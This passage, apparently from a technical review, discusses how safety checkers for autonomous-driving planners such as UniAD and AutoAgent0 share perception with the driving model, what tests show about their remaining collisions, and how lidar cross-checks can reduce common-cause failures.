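A safety checker can save computation by using the driving model's own perception. UniAD, for example, detects and tracks objects before planning, as Guan and colleagues describe, and engineers could pass these results to a checker with little extra computation. The checker would catch a plan that drives through a detected pedestrian, but not one that drives through a pedestrian UniAD had failed to detect.

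In tests, replacing the safeguards' own perception with the true scene removed almost 90 per cent of BarrierNet's remaining crashes, but only about 15 per cent of Argus's remaining collisions. Most of Argus's remaining collisions must therefore have other causes, such as wrong predictions or late takeovers, and better perception alone would not make it safe. These tests do not measure common-cause failure. To measure it, engineers would have to label the objects in recorded drives and count how often the checker detects those that the driver missed.

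AutoAgent0's results are weak evidence that a safeguard helps less when it shares a detector with the driving policy. AutoAgent0 eliminated about 55 per cent of the failed routes of UniAD and SparseDriveV2, but only 35 per cent of BridgeDrive's. It uses the same detector as BridgeDrive, with added modules for pedestrians and stationary obstacles, so both may miss the same hazards. But BridgeDrive failed less often to begin with, so its remaining failures may have been harder to prevent.

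Using different sensors reduces the dependence. A lidar can measure a solid object in the road even if no network recognises it. An optional part of AutoAgent0 looks for lidar returns that match no detected object, and for detected objects with too few lidar returns. It then uses a vision-language model to check whether the object is real. This can remove phantom obstacles that would stop the car. But if the model wrongly rejects a real obstacle, the checker ignores an obstacle the lidar measured correctly.
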